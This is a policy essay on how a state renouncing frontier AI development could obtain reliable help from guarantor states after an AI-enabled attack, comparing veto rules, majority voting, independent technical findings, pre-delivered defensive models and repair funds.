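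An attack with advanced AI, unlike a nuclear explosion, might look like a software fault, a criminal theft or a domestic political movement. Patell and Guest list cyberattacks and foreign influence campaigns among the possible uses of powerful AI, and such a campaign could do damage for years without the victim being clearly under attack on any single day. It would therefore be very hard to define what should trigger a promise of help. A guarantor protecting the attacker could keep asking for better evidence instead of using its veto, as it could after a suspicious outbreak of disease under the Biological Weapons Convention.

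Verification would also be better at checking the assured state's promise than the guarantor's. Frontier training needs large data centres that inspectors can find and count. The draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. That is a reasonable way to check whether a country has kept its promise not to build. Checking that a guarantor has not misused a model is much harder. Patell and Guest point out that other governments would have to be sure that the known systems were harmless and that no secret ones existed. Anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can also cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

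Governments control their nuclear weapons, but private firms build the most capable AI systems, which makes responsibility even harder to assign. A government could deny having ordered what a firm's system did, and other countries may not believe it. Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's work as an extension of American state power. They also cite US defence awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, as evidence that the government wants these capabilities for itself.

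However, a company can help a victim without a Council vote, by warning of a weakness, supplying a repair or lending its best model for defence. This is an advantage over the nuclear case, in which few private firms could offer anything of comparable value. But the company's own government could forbid the help, perhaps through export controls. If that government was the attacker or the attacker's protector, its ban would block the help as effectively as a veto.

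Sending technical help is also less likely to lead to war than sending troops, so governments might accept majority voting for defensive software, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did for protective equipment. A guarantor could supply some of this help before any attack, when it had no particular attacker to protect.

It is uncertain how much such help would achieve. Scher and colleagues expect some AI-assisted weapons, perhaps biological ones, to be much easier to use than to defend against. Defence may eventually win in other areas, such as computer security, but even there they expect a period when AI can attack essential systems that nobody has yet secured. A guarantor might also hesitate to share a model that finds security weaknesses, since the recipient could use it to attack someone else.

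A consensus rule is more dangerous when attacks can do damage quickly. The draft treaty's timetable is fast by diplomatic standards, but a cyberattack could disable a country's payment systems well before the five days for clarification were up. The executive council then has no fixed deadline for its decision, so a permanent member could defeat a promise of emergency help just by asking for another week.

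The deepest difference is that a promise of restraint about advanced AI would have to hold after the guarantor had become much more powerful than it was when it signed. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A government that promised in 1995 not to use nuclear weapons already had them, and its neighbours knew roughly what the weapons could do. Governments often keep their word because they would lose trade, allies or reputation by breaking it, and a country with overwhelming AI might no longer care about those losses. Its leaders, or their aims, might also have changed. Patell and Guest consider private diplomatic assurances "cheap talk", useful mainly for opening the way to commitments that demand more of the guarantor.

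They do not assume that AI will produce such dominance, and they cite work concluding that it is unlikely. They also argue that partial reassurance can succeed, since a rival that is only somewhat afraid may decide against war. A state that has given up frontier AI has more at stake in whether the reassurance is reliable. It is not deciding whether to start a preventive war, and its bargaining power is probably greatest before it signs. Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to see this and to demand a share of the technology, or limits on the leader's progress, while they still have the economic and military power to insist. The non-nuclear states were in a similar position in April 1995, before the vote on extending the NPT.

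## Could an AI assurance be designed to survive one guarantor's refusal?

Negotiators could design an AI assurance regime in which no single guarantor could block warnings, repairs, money or defensive software from reaching a state under attack. Forcing a great power to stop its own attack or pay for the damage is much harder, and probably no voting rule can do it.

Excluding the United States and China would remove the most likely attackers from the guarantors, but it would also remove the two governments with the most help to offer a victim. Five other remedies keep both countries as guarantors. They either ensure that help does not depend on any one guarantor's consent or preserve a duty to help when the guarantors fail to reach a joint decision.

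### Separate duties for each guarantor

Each guarantor could owe its help directly to the assured state, so that its duty survived whatever the others decided.

Whether an assurance survives one guarantor's refusal can depend on a single phrase. The Istanbul draft, the *Treaty on Permanent Neutrality and Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2022), would have let Russia block the other guarantors through the words "on the basis of a decision agreed upon by all Guarantor States". NIDS, Japan's defence research institute, prints the clause both with and without those words. Without them, Ukraine would have lost only Russia's own help if Russia refused.

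The draft would also have come into force only when most of the guarantors, "including Russia", had ratified it. Russia alone could therefore have kept the promise from taking effect, which is tolerable only if the assured state gives up nothing until then. Once the draft was in force, each guarantor would have had to take whatever action "may be necessary", but a reluctant government could have decided that very little action was necessary.

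An AI treaty should therefore list what each guarantor will send and how soon. Ukraine's negotiator Davyd Arakhamiya wanted help to arrive within three days, according to Ukrinform's *Arakhamiya in Istanbul*. Although three days is fast for an army, it is slow against a cyberattack, so guarantors would have to send their first engineers or software within hours, while they consult each other.

The main objection to separate duties is that each guarantor judges for itself whether an attack has happened. A government that trades heavily with the accused can say the evidence is weak, or wait for another guarantor to act first.

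### A majority vote without the accused

If the guarantors decide by majority and exclude any guarantor accused of the attack, that state cannot block assistance. The Charter's requirement that parties to a dispute abstain has a similar purpose, but it depends on governments admitting that they are parties. A treaty could avoid arguments over who is a party by suspending the vote of any guarantor named in the complaint.

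The complaint should exclude only the accused state from the vote, because a victim that could also exclude the accused's friends could choose who decides its case. The required majority must then be low enough that one friend cannot block the help. Three votes out of four would meet that requirement, though two friends could still block it.

The leading powers would probably resist majority voting. Aarne and Petrie consider it for the rules built into AI chips, and expect major states to bargain for enough votes to block a change alone. If a change needs seven votes out of ten, for example, a state with four can stop it. Major states would have reason to want that many votes, since the others might vote to slow down a type of chip used mainly in one country, or to make the leader share its technology. States might accept majority rule if they were unsure who would be outvoted, but the United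 States and China are less unsure than anyone because they are the most likely targets of a complaint.

### Help that flows unless members vote to stop it

Help could also begin when the victim asks for it and continue unless a set number of guarantors vote against it. If the guarantors deadlocked, their duty to help would remain, just as deadlock favoured the return of sanctions under Resolution 2231. If stopping the help took several votes, it would also not depend on any one guarantor's consent.

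Scher and colleagues include a small mechanism of this kind in their draft treaty on superintelligence. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits on AI training immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would last thirty days and then need approval from the executive council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An assurance treaty could adopt the same thirty-day rule for emergency repairs. It would need clearer wording, though, because another clause in the draft lets council members veto the technical body's decisions without specifying whether they can do so before the thirty days end.

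A state might invent or exaggerate an attack to obtain a better model or more chips. Guarantors would therefore want to be able to stop the help, but so would a powerful attacker. Patell and Guest describe the same dilemma for automatic penalties: a dominant state might escape a penalty that can be halted, but a false alarm might be disastrous if the penalty cannot be halted. The dilemma is milder for help because an unnecessary software repair seldom does much damage.

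### A finding by an independent technical body

A treaty could have technical experts decide whether an attack has occurred and oblige the guarantors to act on their finding. No guarantor could then withhold consent by disputing the facts.

The treaty should have experts determine separately whether an attack has occurred and who was responsible. Engineers might confirm within hours that hostile software has disabled a country's payment system, but need months to establish who put it there, if they ever can. The victim needs help as soon as the experts confirm the attack. If emergency help depends only on that confirmation, nobody has to accuse a guarantor first, and a guarantor that blocks the help will draw suspicion to itself.

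Real independence would be hard to achieve. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body serves four years and can serve a second term, but the United States and China must agree on each appointment. Either could threaten to block a second term over an unwelcome finding. Members of the executive council also fund the body. The biggest problem for a small state is that the body must give both governments everything it learns, unfiltered. If a state attacked by the United States gave the body its network records, the United States would receive them too.

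An assurance regime would need a head who serves a single long term, funding paid years in advance, and a right to withhold evidence from the accused until the emergency is over. Even then, many of the best investigators and models would belong to companies in the two countries most likely to be investigated.

### Help in the assured state's hands

The surest way to remove the need for consent is to deliver the help before anyone attacks. Governments with much stronger promises than an AI assurance already act as if they believe this. IGCC, a University of California research institute, reports in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* that Poland raised its military budget by 60 per cent after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, although President Biden had promised to defend every inch of NATO territory.

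A guarantor could supply a defensive AI model in advance. With the tamper-resistant chips that Aarne and Petrie propose, the assured state could run a shared model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the supplier could not take it back. The chips might also permanently allow the use of models that the authorities had once approved as safe. If the chips needed a licence to operate, the designers could let any one of several major states grant it, so the chips would stop only if all of those states refused. No version of this hardware yet exists that rival governments would trust, and the permanent permission would be especially hard to build into early versions.

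A model also goes out of date. With progress as fast as it was in 2026, a model delivered in January could be a poor defence against an attacker's newest system by December, and the assured state would need its supplier's consent for an update. Regular updates from two or more suppliers would reduce the problem. A missed delivery would at least give the assured state a warning before an attack.

Computing capacity is easier to hold on to. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise of restraint, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An assured state that hosted them would gain computing power as well as leverage over the United States. But hardware that can run a defensive model can often train a new one, so the other guarantors would want inspectors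 on site to check that the host was keeping its own promise.

Guarantors could also deposit money with a third party. As a deterrent, a deposit has to be huge. In Patell and Guest's formal model, a penalty restrains an aggressive government only if it is at least as large as the government's gain from dominating its rival:

penalty ≥ gain from attacking

The gain from attacking could be enormous, and advanced AI might make the attacker so rich that a deposit that looked large at signing no longer mattered. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. They also point out that a government could wait until it got its deposit back and attack the next day.

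A fund meant to pay for repairs can be much smaller than one meant to deter an attack. If an attack does $2 billion of damage and is worth $50 billion to the attacker, a $2 billion deposit would hardly deter it, but would pay for all the repairs. The holder should be able to release the money once damage is found, without waiting for proof of who was responsible.

### Five guarantors, one of them accused

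Simple arithmetic shows how much the decision rule can matter. Suppose an assured state has five guarantors and accuses one of them of an attack. The accused always refuses to help. Each of the other four decides independently, supporting help with probability 0.7 if the attack is real and 0.2 if the accusation is false.

The chance that exactly *k* of the four states support helping is the number of ways to choose *k* states from four, multiplied by *p* for each supporter and by 1 − *p* for each opponent. In a real attack, the chance of exactly three supporters is 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 = 0.4116.

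| Supporters among the four | Real attack (*p* = 0.7) | False accusation (*p* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3⁴ = 0.0081 | 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 |
| 1 | 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³ = 0.0756 | 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.4096 |
| 2 | 6 × 0.7² × 0.3² = 0.2646 | 6 × 0.2² × 0.8² = 0.1536 |
| 3 | 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 = 0.4116 | 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0256 |
| 4 | 0.7⁴ = 0.2401 | 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 |

Each decision rule requires a minimum number of supporters, so the chance of help is the sum of the rows that meet it.

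| Rule | Supporters needed | Help in a real attack | Help after a false accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five guarantors must agree | Impossible, since the accused refuses | 0 | 0 |
| All four others must agree | 4 | 0.24 | 0.002 |
| Three of the four suffice | 3 or more | 0.4116 + 0.2401 = 0.65 | 0.0256 + 0.0016 = 0.03 |
| Help flows unless three of the four vote to stop it | 2 or more | 0.65 + 0.2646 = 0.92 | 0.03 + 0.1536 = 0.18 |
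| Any one may act alone | 1 or more | 1 − 0.0081 = 0.99 | 1 − 0.4096 = 0.59 |

Excluding the accused guarantor from the vote matters even when help is sent unless the guarantors vote to stop it. If the accused could vote, it would need only two others to join it in blocking help, and the chance of help in a real attack would fall from 0.92 to 0.65.

Under a more generous rule, guarantors also send more help by mistake. Changing from "three of the four suffice" to "help flows unless three vote to stop it" raises the chance of help by 0.26 in a real attack and by 0.15 after a false accusation. If real and false accusations are equally common, the change is worthwhile as long as mistaken help does less than about 1.7 times as much harm as justified help does good. Letting any guarantor act alone raises the chance by only another 0.08 in a real attack, but by another 0.41 after a false accusation.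 Under the same assumption, this further change is worthwhile only if mistaken help does less than about a fifth as much harm as justified help does good.

A treaty should not use the same rule for sending a software repair or a team of engineers, which would often pass even the stricter test, as for sabotaging the accused state's data centres, which would not.

### How far to trust the numbers

The figure of 0.7 is an assumption, but the historical record allows a rough check. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, a 2025 study by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, estimates that over two centuries, members fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars triggered. The rate has been lower since the Second World War, particularly for alliances of several states, although that result depends largely on a few closely related cases. *Measuring alliance reliability*, from Norway's defence research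 establishment (FFI), adds that such studies leave out the alliances that worked best, because an alliance that deters an attack is never tested in a war.

The other guarantors might be much less willing to help if the United States or China attacked a small country. If each supported help with probability 0.4, the chance of help would be 0.03 when all four must agree, 0.18 when three suffice, 0.52 when help is given by default and 0.87 when any one may act. The choice between a majority vote and default help would then matter even more than it does at a probability of 0.7.

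The assumption that the guarantors decide independently is less safe, because the other four would probably see the same intelligence, depend on the same suppliers and fear the same retaliation. If all four always made the same choice, the chance of help would be 0.7 under every rule except the one that needs the accused state's agreement. If they acted as a bloc half the time and independently the other half, the chance that at least one would help would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.85. Choosing guarantors from different regions and alliances, with different chip suppliers, could make their decisions less alike.

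One state's help may also not be enough. If the United States attacks and only China has a comparable system, the chance of adequate help can't exceed the 0.7 chance that China helps, whatever the voting rule and however many other governments send engineers. It would be zero if China had its own reasons to stay out. Only help delivered before the attack avoids this limit, and it must still be up to date when the attack comes.

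### Would the leading powers join without a veto?

The United States and China could make a veto a condition of joining an AI assurance, as the great powers did with the UN in 1945. Russia reportedly demanded a veto over Ukraine's security guarantees in the Istanbul talks, and those guarantees were the most important sticking point, according to the New York Times account summarised in Kyiv Independent's *NYT publishes purported draft of Ukraine-Russia peace treaty from 2022*. Finke argues that a government is less likely to sign an AI treaty, and more likely to cheat on it, if it has to surrender too much of its freedom.

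An assured state can lose more from the leading powers' veto than it gains from their membership. Suppose half of all serious AI attacks come from the two leading powers or states they protect. A regime in which both have a veto could help in the other half at best. A regime without them that helped in every case would do more good if its help were more than half as effective. Its help might well be that effective in restoring networks and paying for damage, but probably not in stopping an attack by a frontier system while it is under way.

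Negotiators could combine those two regimes by letting the leading powers keep a veto over coercion but not over help, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A leading power would lose little. It could not stop another country's engineers from repairing a hospital's computers, but nobody could use the treaty to order sanctions or an attack against it. If a leading power refused even these terms, the assured state would learn something important about that power's intentions while it could still decide not to give up frontier development.

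### Helping the victim and coercing the attacker

Other governments can give the victim repairs, warnings, spare computing capacity and money without entering the attacker's territory or needing anything from it, so a treaty can provide for this help without requiring the attacker's consent. Under such a treaty, the attacker could not vote to block the help, but it could still interfere in other ways, for example by attacking the networks again.

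Coercion is different because its success depends on what the attacker does. Other states can impose sanctions, seize assets or use force, but a nuclear-armed government may accept the losses and carry on. If other states outvoted it, it could ignore the resulting order, and trying to enforce that order might start a war between nuclear powers.

Some proposals would make coercion automatic instead. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could install switches in each other's large chip clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters. Patell and Guest consider a mechanism that would cut the power to a country's main military data centres if sensors detected that it had struck first. If such devices worked, they would penalise a violator without a vote.

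They would also be very dangerous if they went wrong. A third country might forge the signals of a first strike to have a rival disabled. A nuclear power that suddenly lost its military data centres could reasonably think that a war had begun, and might respond before anyone discovered the mistake. It would therefore be sensible to make only low-risk, reversible help automatic. Anything aimed at the accused should wait for a finding on who was responsible and a deliberate decision by governments, even though a veto may then stop it.

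Help can look threatening too, since visiting engineers could spy on a neighbouring country and a defensive model could be used to attack. Tight limits on where the help can operate would make it less alarming. Patell and Guest note that a rule about location is easier to build into a weapon than a rule against striking first, because the weapon has to detect only its location, not who started the fighting. The same reasoning favours locking defensive drones to the victim's territory and defensive software to its networks.

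None of this guarantees that a leading power will keep its promise of restraint, so it has to see some advantage in keeping it. Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of when two rival powers would keep an agreement to restrain their AI development. Keeping the existing balance is worth 1 to each, winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing is worth nothing. A race ends in catastrophe for both with probability *d*, and if it does not, the power that cheats first wins with probability *w*. Cheating is unattractive when

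*W* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a power should keep the agreement unless cheating gives it at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent. But the model describes a race between equals. Bullying a small country carries much less risk of catastrophe, so the leading powers could keep their agreement with each other and still break their promises to everyone else. An assured state can make bullying less profitable by recovering quickly, which is another reason to put its effort into help.

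### What to do about guarantors that fail to act

A separate legal duty makes refusal more embarrassing, but the record of alliances suggests that some guarantors will refuse anyway. A treaty could also make refusal more expensive by having each guarantor deposit money that goes automatically to the assured state if the promised engineers or software do not arrive by the deadline. It is much easier to establish whether a shipment has arrived than who launched an attack, so the guarantor would have less to dispute. A rich guarantor might still prefer losing the deposit to helping, but the assured state could spend the money on help from someone else.

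The assured state could also suspend its own promise if the guarantors missed the deadline after a confirmed attack. It could then train more capable models until the guarantors met their obligations. It would need no vote to do this, but catching up would be slow. The other parties would worry that a state might stage an attack to escape its obligations. The independent body's finding of damage would provide some protection against that, and inspectors could stay during the suspension.

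By contrast, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a state that withdraws to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Other countries may still take Protective Actions against it afterwards, including military ones. These terms fit the treaty's purpose, because a single successful project anywhere could be catastrophic for everyone. But a state whose guarantors had abandoned it would have no lawful way to recover what it gave up. If a treaty needs renunciation to be permanent, the assured state has an even stronger case for receiving the promised help in advance.

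### What a state should ask for before giving up frontier development

A state that agrees to give up frontier AI development should first demand things it can hold: a defensive model with scheduled updates, enough computing capacity to run it, and a repair fund that no guarantor controls. It should give up development in stages as these arrive, and stop giving up more if a delivery is late. If it gives up everything on the first day, it will have little left to bargain with when the first update is due.

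The written promise should name each guarantor, the help it owes and the hour by which that help must start. Confirmed damage should be enough to trigger the help, even if the attacker is unknown. No single guarantor should be able to block emergency help, and an accused guarantor should have no vote on it. Lawyers for the assured state should search the whole text for phrases such as "by common agreement" or "following a joint decision", because just one could undo all the guarantors' separate duties.

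The state should also insist on a rehearsal. Guarantors could stage a mock attack on part of its network before the renunciation takes effect, and repeat it every year with a different guarantor playing the accused. This would test whether the engineers have visas, whether the model runs on local hardware and whether anyone answers the telephone at night, though it could not show whether a government will be brave in a real crisis.

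Few countries could obtain all this alone, since most have no frontier programme to trade. A group might do better, particularly if it included suppliers of chipmaking equipment, electricity or important minerals. Its members could also promise to help one another, which would give each of them some guarantors with no frontier AI of their own to attack it with.

A state may reasonably accept a veto over sanctions and force if the United States or China will not sign without one. It would lose little, because it could hardly have relied on such measures against either of them. A veto over repairs, money or software updates would deprive it of the help it is most likely to need, and a state offered those terms should keep its right to build.
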